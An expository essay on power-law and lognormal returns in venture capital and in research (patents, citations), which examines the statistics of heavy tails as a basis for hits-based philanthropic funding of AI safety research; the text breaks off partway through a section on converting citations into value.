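# Power-law returns in venture capital and hits-based funding of AI safety research

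## Heavy tails and the arithmetic behind them

Venture capitalists buy stakes in young companies. Most of the companies fail or do little more than return the money, and a few grow so much that they earn most of the profit. Scientific research seems to have a similar pattern, with a small number of results accounting for much of its value. In 2016 the American grantmaker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, used this similarity to defend "hits-based giving", which means funding whatever has the highest expected value, even if most grants will probably fail. It is also a leading philanthropic funder of AI safety research, so the soundness of the comparison matters for how a good deal of that research is funded.

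### Venture funds and alignment research

A venture fund raises money from outside investors, typically pension funds, endowments and wealthy individuals, for a fixed term, usually ten years. Its managers spend most of the money in the first two or three years on minority stakes in a few dozen startups. Money comes back at an exit, when another company buys the startup or its shares list on a stock exchange. Until then the managers have only marks, interim valuations that they usually take from the startup's latest funding round. The blog post *Power Laws in Venture* (Reaction Wheel, 2015) puts the average holding period at four years. The fund's term limits how long that average can be. If exits arrive at random at a steady rate, a fund that wants to exit 80% of its stakes within eight years needs an average holding period of about five years. The return multiple on a stake is the money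 returned divided by the money put in. It cannot fall below zero, because an investor can lose only the stake, and it has no obvious ceiling. *What AngelList Data Says About Power-Law Returns In Venture Capital* (Othman, 2020) cites the best-known case, Peter Thiel's half-million-dollar investment in Facebook, which returned roughly $1.1 billion. That is a multiple of 2,200, enough to cover the total loss of 2,199 other stakes of the same size.

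Alignment research aims to make AI systems reliably act as their developers and users intend. It includes training methods meant to keep a model honest, attempts to interpret a model's internal computations, tests for deceptive behaviour, and theory about how systems more capable than today's could go wrong. The companies that build the most advanced models fund a large part of it. Philanthropic funders support much of the work at universities and independent nonprofits, and some governments fund research through bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute. Much of the output is papers, code and techniques that anyone may use, so it is never valued through an exit such as an acquisition or public offering.

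### Lognormals and power laws

Most everyday quantities, such as human height, cluster around a typical value. Newman notes in *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* that the tallest adult man on record was 272 cm tall and the shortest 57 cm, a ratio of 4.8. The largest American town has at least 150,000 times the population of the smallest. Town sizes have a heavy-tailed distribution, which means that very large values are common enough for a few cases to make up much of the total. Removing New York from a list of American cities therefore changes the average population noticeably, while removing the tallest man from a full stadium hardly changes the average height.

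The lognormal is one kind of heavy-tailed distribution, and it arises when many independent factors multiply. Othman gives the example of a company whose value rises or falls by a random percentage each day. After some years, its value is the starting value times many random factors. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, and the sum of many independent terms tends toward a bell curve, so the logarithm of the company's value does too, and the value itself has a long right tail.

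In a power law, the share of cases above a size $x$ falls as $x$ to the power of minus $a$, beyond some minimum size. With the minimum set at 1,

$$P(X > x) = x^{-a}.$$

The number $a$ is the tail exponent, and a smaller $a$ means a more extreme distribution. Each tenfold increase in size divides the share of cases above that size by $10^a$, whatever the starting size. At $a = 1.3$ that factor is about 20, so out of 10,000 cases, roughly 500 exceed 10, 25 exceed 100, and one exceeds 1,000. At $a = 3$ the factor is 1,000, so ten cases in 10,000 exceed 10 and most likely none exceeds 100. In a lognormal distribution the factor grows with each tenfold increase, so its far tail thins faster than any power law's.

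Published exponents follow two conventions that differ by one. The share of cases above $x$ falls as $x^{-a}$, where $a$ is the tail exponent. Many papers instead quote the exponent of the density, the relative frequency of cases at $x$, which falls as $x^{-\alpha}$ with $\alpha = a + 1$. Othman's estimate of 2.3 for early-stage venture investments is a density exponent, so the tail exponent is 1.3. Newman and Reaction Wheel also quote density exponents, while Taleb's *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) uses the tail exponent. The threshold below which the mean does not exist is therefore 2 for the density exponent and 1 for the tail exponent.

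The usual way to look for a power law is to draw a log-log plot. The horizontal axis shows size, the vertical axis shows the share of cases at least that large, and both use logarithmic scales, so equal distances represent equal ratios. On Othman's plot of profitable investments, a point at 22 on the horizontal axis and 0.01 on the vertical axis means that 1% of those investments returned at least 22 times the money invested. Taking logarithms of the formula above gives $\log P = -a \log x$, so a power law appears as a straight line with slope $-a$, while a lognormal appears as a curve that bends downward.

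On a log-log plot, it is hard to tell the straight line of a power law from the gentle curve of a lognormal distribution. Newman takes the product of 100 random factors, each of which typically varies up or down by a factor of about 2.7. The result is close to lognormal, but its curve is apparent only over a range of more than four orders of magnitude, and many real data sets span less than that. Measuring the slope with a ruler or an ordinary regression is also unreliable. Newman generated a million numbers from a power law with a density exponent of 2.5, fitted a line to their histogram, and got an exponent of 2.26 with a supposed error of 0.02.

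Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007) set out a stricter procedure in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*. It estimates the exponent and the minimum size from the data, tests whether a power law is a plausible fit, and then compares it with rivals such as the lognormal. They applied it to 24 data sets that other researchers had conjectured to follow power laws, and ruled out a power law for some. Passing shows only that a data set is consistent with a power law, and in most such cases the law holds only for the larger values. This is also true of returns on venture investments, since Othman found no power law among the investments that lost money.

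### Means, medians and top shares

For a power law with minimum 1 and tail exponent $a$, the mean is $a/(a-1)$ and the median is $2^{1/a}$. At $a = 1.3$, the mean is 4.33 and the median is 1.70, so the median is well under half the mean. About 85% of cases fall below the mean.

The share of the total that the largest cases hold takes two steps to work out. The top fraction $p$ of cases begins at the size $h$ for which $h^{-a} = p$, so $h = p^{-1/a}$. Above any cutoff a power law has the same shape as the whole, only scaled up, so the cases above $h$ average $h$ times the overall mean. Their share of the total is therefore $p$ times $h$, or

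$$p^{(a-1)/a}.$$

Newman derives the formula in terms of the density exponent, and Taleb and Douady (2014), in *On the Super-Additivity and Estimation Biases of Quantile Contributions*, derive it in the form given here. At $a = 1.3$ the top 1% of cases starts at a size of 34.5 and holds about 35% of the total. The average size within that top 1% is about 150, so even among the winners a few giants do most of the work. These are the values for four exponents:

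| Tail exponent | Mean | Median | Cases below the mean | Share of top 1% | Share of top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 11.00 | 1.88 | 93% | 66% | 81% |
| 1.3 | 4.33 | 1.70 | 85% | 35% | 59% |
| 2 | 2.00 | 1.41 | 75% | 10% | 32% |
| 3 | 1.50 | 1.26 | 70% | 5% | 22% |

Every row is a power law, but the top 1%'s share of the value varies widely with the exponent. A funder who missed the whole top 1% would lose a twentieth of the value at an exponent of 3 and two thirds at 1.1. Saying that a quantity "follows a power law" is therefore not very informative without the exponent. Confusing the conventions for the exponent can also cause large errors. Anyone who reads Othman's 2.3 as a tail exponent will calculate a top-1% share of 7% instead of 35%.

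At a tail exponent of 1 or below, the mean is infinite. Newman explains that any actual sample still has a finite average, but this average varies widely between samples and tends to rise as the sample grows. Othman points out that an infinite mean would make any early-stage investment worth making at any price. In practice, outcomes have an upper limit. Reaction Wheel gives the example of earthquakes, whose size cannot exceed the energy stored in the earth's crust. Similarly, a startup cannot be worth more than the world economy.

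How close venture returns might come to that line depends on how fast startups grow and how long they take to exit. In a model from Reaction Wheel, every successful startup grows at a constant rate $g$ and exits at a random moment, after an average wait of $i$ years. After $T$ years the multiple is $e^{gT}$, which exceeds $x$ only if the wait is longer than $(\ln x)/g$. If exits arrive at a steady rate, the probability of that is $x^{-1/(gi)}$, a power law with tail exponent $1/(gi)$. With growth of 26% a year, compounded continuously, and an average wait of four years, the exponent is 0.96, which is below 1, so the mean is infinite. With a three-year wait, the exponent is 1.28 and the mean is about 4.5, so small differences in the inputs can matter a great deal. The model is crude, since real growth slows as companies get larger (a limitation acknowledged in the post), but it shows that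 steady growth and random timing can produce a power law without a special class of exceptional companies.

### Why small samples mislead

Suppose someone draws 50 cases from the power law with $a = 1.3$ and averages them to estimate the true mean of 4.33. The top 1% of cases contribute a third of that mean, and the chance that a sample of 50 contains none of them is $0.99^{50}$, or about 60%. Samples without one have an expected average of about 2.9, a third too low. The other samples are too high on average, some of them by a wide margin, because a single draw of 1,000 adds 20 to the average of 50 cases. The errors cancel across all possible samples, but someone with only one sample will usually get too low a figure. The same arithmetic matters when a funder decides how many projects to back.

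When returns follow a power law, their average becomes stable only slowly as data accumulates. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* tabulates how many observations different distributions need for their average to be as stable as the average of 30 observations from a bell curve. One-sided distributions with power-law tails need 737 observations at an exponent of 1.5 and about 1.9 million at 1.25. No venture firm has made 1.9 million investments, and no foundation has made nearly that many grants.

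Small samples also tend to understate concentration because they often miss the largest outcomes, which would add equally to the top group's holdings and to the total, raising the top group's share. Taleb and Douady simulated a power law with $a = 1.1$, where the true share of the top 1% is 66%. The measured share averaged 41% in samples of 1,000 and only 61% even in samples of 100 million. If a modest data set shows that a few projects produced 40% of the value, the true concentration may well be higher.

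As a partial remedy, *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* recommends first estimating the tail exponent, which uses information from every observation, and then computing the mean from the formula. The best estimate of $a$ is one divided by the average of $\ln x$, with $x$ again scaled to a minimum of 1, and its standard error is about $a/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ cases. With 100 cases and an estimate of 1.3, the standard error is 0.13. Moving the exponent by that much in either direction changes the top 1%'s share from 25% (at 1.43) to 51% (at 1.17). The method also assumes that the power law continues past the largest observed case, which Clauset and colleagues warn is hard to establish. If the real distribution is lognormal, the calculation will probably overestimate the mean.

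### Value before, after and compared with what

The return multiples in this arithmetic are ex post values, meaning what a project turned out to be worth. Ex ante value is what a funder could expect the project to be worth when deciding whether to back it. The two can have differently shaped distributions. For example, lottery tickets are all worth the same before the draw but very different amounts after it. Counterfactual value is the difference a grant or result made compared with what would have happened without it. A grant to a team that would otherwise have raised the same money elsewhere has little counterfactual value, even if the team's results become celebrated.

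## How venture capital returns are distributed

Investors keep most exit prices private, even though those prices ought to make venture capital one of the easier fields in which to measure ex post value. Comprehensive data on private companies are not public, so *Probabilistic Modeling of Venture Capital Portfolio Outliers* (Sakamoto, Koyluoglu et al., 2026) uses stock-market prices to estimate how much startups tend to succeed or fail together. Most of the evidence on single deals comes from a few firms that have released summaries of their own records, often just a chart or some percentages in a blog post.

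### What investors have published

The two largest data sets come from Correlation Ventures, a firm that picks its investments with a statistical model. The first covers more than 21,000 financings from 2004 to 2013. *Venture Outcomes are Even More Skewed Than You Think* (Levine, 2014) reports that 65% of them returned less than the money put in, 10% returned at least five times as much, and 4% at least ten times. This is a good deal worse than the pattern venture capitalists often describe, in which a third of their companies fail, a third return the money and a third do well. Levine calculated that a $100 million fund that made 20 average investments would get back about $206 million before fees, and that nearly half of this would come from an expected 0.8 of a company. A real fund might not own any such company, in which case it would fail to return its investors' capital after fees.

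Correlation Ventures counted each financing separately, so a startup that raised money four times appears four times. The later investors usually have a lower multiple because they paid more for their shares. The percentages therefore mix very early deals with late ones, made when the companies had less room to grow.

Correlation later repeated the analysis on a second set of over 27,000 investments from 2009 to 2018, described in *Venture Capital Portfolio Construction* (Farina, Arpaia and colleagues, 2023). The results hardly changed. *The Markets Are Great . . . but Venture Outcomes Haven’t Changed Much* (Levine, 2019) reported that almost two thirds of the previous decade's financings had lost money and fewer than 4% had returned ten times or more, despite years of rising markets.

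Horsley Bridge, which invests in venture funds, shared figures on just over 7,000 of those funds' investments with Andreessen Horowitz, a venture firm whose own funds it backs. About half of the investments lost money, while the 6% that returned at least ten times their cost produced 60% of all returns, according to Evans's *In praise of failure*. That 6% received only 4.5% of the money invested, according to Dixon's *Performance Data and the ‘Babe Ruth’ Effect in Venture Capital* (2015). The data probably begin in 1985, the date given by Evans and Dixon, who had the figures from Horsley Bridge, and by the journalist Sebastian Mallaby in a passage quoted in Startup-Book's *The Power Law and Venture Capital* (2022). Farina and colleagues say 1975, citing a later web article.

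Dixon also sorted the funds by their overall return. The best funds lost money on more of their deals than the good ones did, but their winners were far larger. For deals that returned more than ten times the investment, Evans gives an average of 26.7 times in funds that returned three to five times their money and 64.3 times in funds that returned more than five times. The sorting partly explains this gap, because a single very large winner can put a fund in the top group. It doesn't explain the higher loss rate, which is therefore better evidence that the managers of the best funds took bigger risks.

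Value was even more concentrated at Y Combinator, a firm that backs startups at their earliest stage. Graham (2012), in *Black Swan Farming*, valued all the companies his firm had funded at about $10 billion and attributed about three quarters of that to Dropbox and Airbnb. The firm had funded 280 companies, according to a passage from Mallaby in Advisor Perspectives' *How Venture Capital Thrives by Betting on Weirdness* (2022). If 0.7% of companies hold 75% of the total value, the formula for top shares gives a tail exponent of about 1.06, though two companies are far too few to estimate it reliably. Both were still private in 2012, so most of the $10 billion consisted of paper valuations. Graham adds that the best ideas look like bad ones at first. If he is right, estimates made before investing will be least reliable for the companies that matter most.

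Some published shares are higher still because they refer to gains, meaning money returned minus money invested. Cambridge Associates' *Venture Capital Disrupts Itself* compared the gains on the 100 best investments with those of the whole industry for each of 18 years. The top 100 accounted for at least 72% of gains in every year, and for 217% in 2001, when all the other deals together lost money. Horsley Bridge's 60% is not directly comparable because it is a share of money returned, which cannot exceed 100%.

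### What the summaries imply about the tail

Any two points on a log-log plot give a slope, so even a few percentages allow a rough calculation of the tail exponent. Among Correlation's first set of financings, 35% returned at least their cost and 4% at least ten times. The share fell by a factor of 8.75 over a tenfold rise in the multiple, which gives an exponent of $\log_{10} 8.75$, or 0.94. The same calculation works for other pairs of points:

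| Data | Multiples compared | Share of deals above each | Tail exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation Ventures, 2004–2013 | 1 and 10 | 35% and 4% | 0.94 |
| Horsley Bridge, 1985–2014 | 1 and 10 | about 50% and 6% | 0.92 |
| Correlation Ventures, 2004–2013 | 1 and 5 | 35% and 10% | 0.78 |
| Correlation Ventures, 2004–2013 | 5 and 10 | 10% and 4% | 1.32 |

The two firms disagree about how many deals lose money, but their figures fall at almost the same rate between 1x and 10x. An exponent below 1 would imply an infinite mean only if the slope stayed the same forever. In Correlation's data, the slope steepens from 0.78 to 1.32 before returns even reach 10x, which is more than rounding could explain.

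Horsley Bridge's big winners also suggest that the distribution is steeper above 10x than between 1x and 10x. In a power law with exponent $a$, returns above 10x average $10a/(a-1)$, so an average of 26.7x corresponds to an exponent of 1.6, and an average of 64.3x to one of 1.18. Both estimates are rough, and small samples tend to push them up, but both are higher than the 0.92 between 1x and 10x.

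The blog Reaction Wheel collected sixteen estimates of the tail exponent from venture and angel investing and from the growth of young companies. They range from 0.68 to 1.27, and fourteen are below 1, which would imply an infinite mean. The list mixes returns, company valuations and revenues, which the blogger assumes all have the same exponent. He read many of the values off summary charts, with an error he estimates at 0.1 to 0.2. Five of the estimates are for funds of different sizes and come from data by the investment firm StepStone that Levine had published in *Some more data on Venture outcomes*. These five alone span the full range, with no steady trend from small funds to large. An exponent taken from a summary chart also depends mostly on modest winners, because they are by far the most numerous. The list shows that returns are very unequal, but it is weak evidence that their mean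 is infinite.

### The AngelList fit

Othman had better data because he could see the return on each investment. AngelList runs a platform on which groups of investors back one startup at a time. He took every such investment made before the startup's Series C, typically its third large round after the seed money. Each investment also had to be at least a year old by June 2019, in a startup that had exited or changed in valuation. This left 1,808 deals. He got similar results with several other selection rules.

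He then kept only the deals with a realised or unrealised profit, because the losing deals did not follow a power law. He estimated a tail exponent of 1.3 for the profitable deals using open-source code based on the method of Clauset and colleagues.

For comparison, Othman fitted a lognormal to the same returns. It nearly matched the power law for small multiples but fell below it from about 10x. AngelList's best investment had returned more than 100 times its cost, which would be virtually impossible under the fitted lognormal, so he rejected the lognormal in favour of the power law.

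Clauset and colleagues use three steps to test whether data follow a power law. First, they choose the minimum value above which the power law applies. For each candidate minimum, they fit an exponent to the data above it, then keep the minimum whose fitted curve lies closest to the data. Second, they check whether the fit is good enough by generating thousands of artificial data sets from the fitted power law and fitting each one in the same way. If fewer than a tenth of these lie further from their own fitted curves than the real data do from theirs, they rule out the power law. Third, they compare the power law with a rival such as the lognormal by calculating how probable the observed values are under each. Both curves must be fitted to the same values, those above the minimum. If the difference in probability is no larger than chance would usually produce, the comparison is inconclusive.

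Othman's published comparison does not meet this standard. It shows only that one particular lognormal fails in the tail. He reports no minimum, goodness-of-fit result or ratio of probabilities, and relies on a plot and an argument from one very large return. He also fitted his lognormal to data that included many small multiples, which largely determined its shape. A lognormal fitted only to the larger returns could have had a wider spread, and a return of 100x might then have been unremarkable.

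There are also few deals in the region where the curves differ. At most 18 deals, 1% of the profitable ones, returned at least 22 times their cost. If the exponent of 1.3 holds between 10x and 22x, fewer than about 50 deals exceeded 10x. An exponent estimated from 50 deals has a standard error of about 0.18, so the tail alone could not reliably distinguish 1.1 from 1.5. In addition, a power law with an exponent of 1.3 that began at exactly 1x would put 1.8% of the profitable deals above 22x, not the 1% shown in the plot. The law may begin at a higher multiple, in which case the exponent is based on fewer than the full 1,808 deals.

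Some analysts still prefer the lognormal. *Portfolio Construction in Venture Capital* runs its simulations on a model by Juergens and colleagues (2022) in which some deals lose everything and the rest follow a lognormal. The two distributions differ greatly at the extremes. Under a power law with an exponent of 1.3, one profitable deal in 400 returns more than 100 times its cost, and such deals hold a quarter of the value. Under a lognormal with the same median and the same share of deals above 10x, deals above 100x would hold about 0.3% of the value. An investor who sees only ordinary outcomes could not tell which distribution applies.

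### Why growth over varying times produces a long tail

Reaction Wheel's model, in which startups grow steadily and exit at random times, gives a theoretical reason to expect something like a power law. If startups grow 30% a year and exit after four years on average, each tenfold rise in value takes almost nine years, and only about one startup in nine goes that long without exiting.

If companies' growth fluctuates randomly and they all run for the same length of time, their returns follow a lognormal distribution, which is the alternative to a power law that Othman tested. But his deals had run for different lengths of time, and a mixture of short and long runs has a fatter tail than a single lognormal. A single lognormal should therefore fit poorly, and that poor fit is compatible with several distributions besides an exact power law.

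Random variation in how long startups grow cannot by itself explain the largest hits. At 30% a year, an investment grows less than 14-fold in ten years and takes almost 18 years to grow a hundredfold, longer than a typical fund lasts. Peter Thiel's stake in Facebook returned 2,200 times his investment between 2004 and 2012, which required average growth of about 2.6-fold a year. Startups must also differ greatly in how fast they grow. Reaction Wheel's model assumes that errors in predicting growth rates cancel out, but the post acknowledges that there is no evidence for this. As an alternative, it suggests that companies that miss their growth targets may fail because nobody will finance them further. That could help explain why the best funds in the Horsley Bridge data had both more failures and larger hits, a combination that a single power law cannot produce.

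*Startup Growth and Venture Returns* (Othman, 2019) found that a startup's growth slows from the second year after its seed round. Othman said in a Kauffman Fellows interview, *Venture Returns With Abe Othman of AngelList* (2019), that a company can expect to grow about as much in its third and fourth years together as in its first. Seed investors benefit because they own shares during the fastest years and their money has the longest time to compound. Slowing growth also limits the tail of returns, since each further tenfold rise takes longer and fewer companies last long enough to complete it.

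### An infinite mean and a ceiling

In the same 2019 work, Othman also concluded that winning seed investments follow a power law with an infinite mean. The average return would then keep rising as an investor bought into more deals, so he recommended backing every credible one. He told Kauffman Fellows that the effect appears only after a little over five years of a startup's life. His data came from seven years of AngelList deals, so only the earliest could have reached that age. The claim therefore depends much more on a model of growth than on a count of finished investments.

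It also differs from his estimate of 1.3 six months later, which implies a finite mean, but the two results describe different groups of deals. The 1,808 deals included Series A and B investments as well as seed investments, and some were only a year old. If compounding over time produces the tail, younger and later-stage deals should have a higher exponent than old seed deals.

Othman has since limited the infinite-mean claim to "credible" deals (*Are “Consensus” Seed Rounds Better?*, 2025). Weaker startups are cheaper to invest in, but their prospects fall faster than their prices. If startups are ranked from best to worst, then below some point even the winners no longer come from a distribution with an infinite mean. Investors cannot observe where that point lies, and Othman told Kauffman Fellows that it is very hard to judge whether a seed deal is credible, since it may consist of two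 people and a set of slides.

Farina and colleagues, of the venture firm Moonfire, object that real returns have a ceiling. They begin with a power law that has a density exponent of 2.05 (a tail exponent of 1.05) and a minimum multiple of 0.35. It fits the broad record fairly well, with 67% of deals losing money and 3% returning at least ten times their cost. But its theoretical mean is 7.35 times the investment, far more than investors in general have earned. Counting every return above 1,000x as exactly 1,000x cuts the mean by almost two thirds, to about 2.6. With a ceiling of 100x, it is about 2.1.

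The real ceiling is unclear. Farina and colleagues put the largest returns of the past two decades between 50x and 1,000x, but also mention an early investment in Google that returned an estimated 20,000 times its cost. A ceiling of 20,000x would put the mean at about 3.3. Any ceiling makes the mean finite, but a model with an infinite mean can still describe small samples. At a tail exponent of 1, the largest of 50 successful investments typically returns about 50 times its cost, so a ceiling of 1,000x would seldom affect it. In samples that small, the average return tends to rise as investors add deals.

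### Marks and missing deals

All these estimates depend on which valuations researchers can see. A startup usually gets a new valuation when it raises money or exits, and both are more likely when business is good. A struggling company may go for years without a new valuation. If researchers average only the valuations they can see, the result is too high.

*The Risk and Return of Venture Capital* (Cochrane, 2005) estimated the size of this error by modelling how a company's value changes over time and how likely a company of a given value is to raise money, exit or close. This correction lowered the estimated average annual return from 698% to 59%. *Risk and Return Characteristics of Venture Capital-Backed Entrepreneurial Companies* (Korteweg and Sorensen, 2010) developed a more general model in which prices appear only occasionally, and more often for companies that are doing well. Its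 correction also lowered the estimate of returns above what market exposure would explain, and it raised the estimated risk. Both papers treat returns as roughly lognormal, so they correct the average without testing the shape of the tail.

AngelList's 1,808 deals have the same gap, because Othman left out investments whose valuation had not changed. He later examined more than 6,000 first seed or pre-seed rounds from 2015 to 2021, and by November 2025 only about half had been followed by a priced round at least 10% higher. Leaving out dormant companies makes the typical deal look better than it was. It probably affects the tail exponent less, because few companies that have gone years without a new price are likely to be worth 20 times their old one.

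AngelList's marks can mislead. No outside auditor has checked them, and they ignore liquidation preferences, which give some shareholders first claim on the money from a sale. New investors often get better terms than earlier ones, so applying their price to every share overstates what the company is worth. Ouyang, Yu and Jagannathan (2020), in *Return to Venture Capital in the Aggregate*, note that this upward bias affects every return measured from a funding round to an exit. It does not affect their own estimate, which combines all the equity in 17,242 ventures first funded between 1980 and 2006 and follows them to an exit or to 2018. The combined return was 22% a year. This figure is more reliable than an average of marks, but it does not show how returns differ between companies.

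Valuations also rise and fall together. *Is Venture Capital Intrinsically Cyclical?* (Othman, 2026) tracked the combined value of almost 1,500 seed investments made from 2015 to 2017, month by month from January 2018. It climbed slowly, surged in the boom of 2021 and 2022, and then levelled off at about five times its starting value. Othman estimates that only about 23% of each month's movement was new and the rest carried over from earlier months. His 2020 study used valuations from June 2019, before the boom, so the same deals would probably have looked more lucrative two years later.

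Because of these shared movements, 1,500 deals provide less information than 1,500 independent ones would. Sakamoto and colleagues model 40 startups, each with a 4% chance of becoming a "unicorn", a company worth at least $1 billion. The chance that none succeeds is 19.6% if their fates are independent, but 32.4% if all 40 belong to one sector and share its ups and downs. The model takes the strength of this connection from models of bank loans, so the direction of the change is more reliable than its size. The usual standard errors for a tail exponent assume independence, so they are too small.

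Platforms and databases also contain only some startups. Othman notes that AngelList has few biotechnology companies, and that his 2026 portfolio lacks firms such as the AI developer Anthropic, which now account for a huge fraction of the remaining value on the platform. Because returns are heavy-tailed, omitting one such company can change the whole result. Omitting failures can distort the result just as much. Othman criticises the data company PitchBook for adding many seed rounds only after a startup has become well known, so the seed rounds of obscure failures may never appear.

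He raised this point against PitchBook's claim that the most expensive seed rounds do much better than the rest. In his own 6,000 rounds, 54.9% of the most expensive tenth later had a higher-priced round, against 48.5% of the others. Hits, meaning returns of ten times or more, had no clear relation to the entry price. The most expensive tenth ranked fifth of the ten groups for hits, and the cheapest ranked sixth. If 4% of the roughly 600 deals in each tenth returned ten times their cost, as in Correlation's data, each tenth would have about 24 hits, and chance alone would often move that number up or down by five. A modest advantage for expensive rounds could easily go unnoticed, but a large one should have been visible. Investors' opinions at the time of funding, as far as prices reflect them, therefore seem to have been a poor guide to which startups would become hits.

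## How research payoffs are distributed

Research has no single measure of success like venture capital's return multiple. Economists have studied how much money inventions earn, while other researchers have counted citations or compared the records of individual scientists. Payoffs are unequal on all of these measures, but much more unequal on some than on others.

### Money earned by inventions

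Scherer and Harhoff (2000), in *Technology Policy for a World of Skew-Distributed Outcomes*, examined eight sets of data on innovations from companies and universities. In each set, the most valuable tenth earned between 48% and 93% of the total return. Scherer, Harhoff and Kukies (2000), in *Uncertainty and the size distribution of rewards from innovation*, give the details:

| Data | Cases | Share of value in top 10% | Tail exponent among the most valuable cases |
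|---|---|---|---|
| German patents, German inventions | 772 | 88% | 0.87 |
| German patents, US inventions | 222 | 81–85% | 0.43 |
| Harvard patent licences | 118 | 84% | 0.71 |
| Patent licences at six US universities | 350–466 a year | 92–93% | 0.61–0.65 |
| Startups (Venture Economics) | 383 | 62% | 0.97 |
| Startups (Horsley Keogh) | 670 | 59% | 0.90 |
| Technology companies after stock-market listing | 110 | 62% | 0.82 |
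| New drugs, 1970s | 98 | 55% | 1.22 |
| New drugs, 1980–1984 | 66 | 48% | 1.36 |

The exponents are approximate, because they come from an ordinary regression on a log-log plot.

The German patents come from 1977 applications. Their owners paid DM 16,075 in renewal fees to keep each one in force until 1995, and the researchers asked them what the patents were worth. The sample excludes patents that owners let lapse, most of which were presumably worth little, so the top tenth of all the 1977 patents would hold an even larger share of the total value.

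The university figures are royalties, so they leave out research that nobody licensed. The drug figures are calculated with the same profit margin for every drug. If the best-selling drugs had higher margins, which Scherer and colleagues think plausible, drug profits were more concentrated than the table shows. All the figures include only what the owner or investor earned, so an invention that saved its users a lot of money but brought in little in royalties would rank low.

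Earnings from inventions are therefore strongly skewed, as venture returns are. Patent values are even more concentrated than the startup returns in the same table. Scherer and colleagues link this to how little each patent covers, since many products rely on several patents.

Harhoff, Vopel and Scherer (1997), in *Exploring the Tail of Patented Invention Value Distributions*, compared how well a power law, a lognormal and the Singh-Maddala distribution (a more flexible curve whose upper tail is also a power law) fitted the value of the German patents. The lognormal fitted best.

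Over a limited range, a very wide lognormal can look like a power law with an exponent below 1. The table's exponents, most of which are below 1, can therefore be consistent with a lognormal, even though a lognormal always has a finite mean and such a power law does not. For the top tenth of patents to hold 88% of the value, the logarithm of value must have a standard deviation of about 2.5. On a log-log plot, that lognormal has a slope of about 0.7 at the top 10% of cases and 1.1 at the top 1%, so a straight line fitted to the top tenth could easily give 0.87. The top 1% would still hold about 55% of the value, so patent value is not much less concentrated under a lognormal than under a power law.

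*The size distribution of innovations revisited* reaches a different conclusion about the extreme tail, finding that innovation values look roughly lognormal overall but have fatter tails than a lognormal. It estimates tail exponents of about 0.6 to 1 for financial returns, so the mean may not exist. As with venture deals, few cases lie in the range where a lognormal and a fatter-tailed distribution differ.

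Most of the observed concentration must come from differences in the size of successes, because a high failure rate cannot produce this much by itself. The economist Edwin Mansfield and his students studied research projects at 16 large companies. On average, 57% of projects met their technical goals, 65% of those reached the market, and 74% of those earned an adequate return, so 27% succeeded overall. If every success had paid the same amount, the top tenth of projects would have held 37% of the value, less than in any row of the table. Scherer and colleagues simulated profits by drawing the three probabilities at random for each of 156 firms and multiplying them by a fixed profit potential, and the top tenth of firms received only 24% of the total.

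Those differences can take years to appear. Scherer and colleagues followed technology companies that went public between 1983 and 1986. An investor who put $1,000 into each of 110 companies would have had about $535,000 by the end of 1995, with 39% of it in Adobe, Concord Computing and Amgen. Among 53 companies still trading in 1995, the tail exponent for the top 13 fell from 1.25 in 1987 to 0.72 in 1995. Most share prices fluctuated almost at random, which spreads values further apart over time. If research results gain value in a similar way, an evaluation after two years will show less concentration than one after ten.

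### Citations to papers

Redner (1998), in *How Popular is Your Paper?*, counted citations up to June 1997 for 783,339 papers published in 1981. About 47% had no citations and 81% had ten or fewer, while 2,103 papers had more than 200, 282 had more than 500, 64 had more than 1,000, and one had 8,907. Redner concluded that the tail probably follows a power law with a density exponent of about 3, which is equivalent to a tail exponent of about 2.

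Redner's published counts allow a rough check. The number of papers falls with an exponent of only about 1.2 between 10 and 85 citations. The exponent rises to 2.0 between 85 and 200 citations, then stays nearly constant, at 2.2 between 200 and 500 and 2.1 between 500 and 1,000, as expected in a power-law tail. However, Redner warns that chance dominates the data beyond about 500 citations, and that citation counts for older papers were still growing.

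Radicchi, Fortunato and Castellano (2008), in *Universality of citation distributions*, favoured a lognormal. They used 74,811 papers from 14 fields, published in 1990, 1999 or 2004. Because fields cite at very different rates, they divided each paper's citations by the average for its field and year. Papers from 1999, for example, averaged 38.7 citations in developmental biology and 5.7 in aerospace engineering. After the division, the distributions for all the fields nearly coincided, and a single lognormal described them well. The logarithm of these relative citation counts had a variance of 1.3, compared with about 6 for the lognormal that matches the German patent values.

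Under Radicchi and colleagues' lognormal, the top 1% of papers in a field hold about 12% of the citations, while in Redner's data, an exponent of 2.1 above 85 citations would give the top 1% roughly a quarter. One reason for the gap is that Redner's pool mixes fields, so the most-cited papers come disproportionately from fields that cite heavily. His pool also includes the many papers with no citations, while Radicchi and colleagues fitted their curve only to papers with at least a tenth of their field's average citations.

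Mixing fields probably does not fully explain Redner's straight tail, because 24,296 papers from one journal, *Physical Review D*, also lay close to the same curve once he divided by average citations. Redner later studied all the *Physical Review* journals over 110 years, and according to *How a "Hit" is Born* (2007), a lognormal fitted those data better than a power law. The lognormal of Radicchi and colleagues has exceptions too. Waltman, van Eck and van Raan repeated that analysis on a larger scale in *Universality of citation distributions revisited* (2011) and found that many fields have similar curves but quite a few do not.

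Citations measure how much attention a paper gets from researchers, which is only loosely related to its value. Radicchi and colleagues note that authors often cite papers for reasons unrelated to merit, and sometimes cite their own work. By their relative measure, an aerospace paper with 20 citations scored higher than a developmental biology paper with 100, but they caution that the aerospace paper is not necessarily more important.

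Redner's later study, *Citation Statistics from 110 Years of Physical Review*, found that the rate at which a paper gains citations rises almost in proportion to the number it already has. One explanation is that authors find papers through the reference lists of other papers, where well-cited work appears more often. A small early lead can grow into a large one, so a paper with 1,000 citations need not be ten times as good as one with 100.

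### Converting citations into value

The value of patents is much more heavy-tailed when measured by financial returns than by citations. *The size distribution of innovations revisited* estimates a tail exponent of 0.6 to 1 for financial returns and 3 to 5 for citations. These exponents imply that the top 1% of patents receive only 2.5% to 5% of all citations but could earn more than half of all financial returns.

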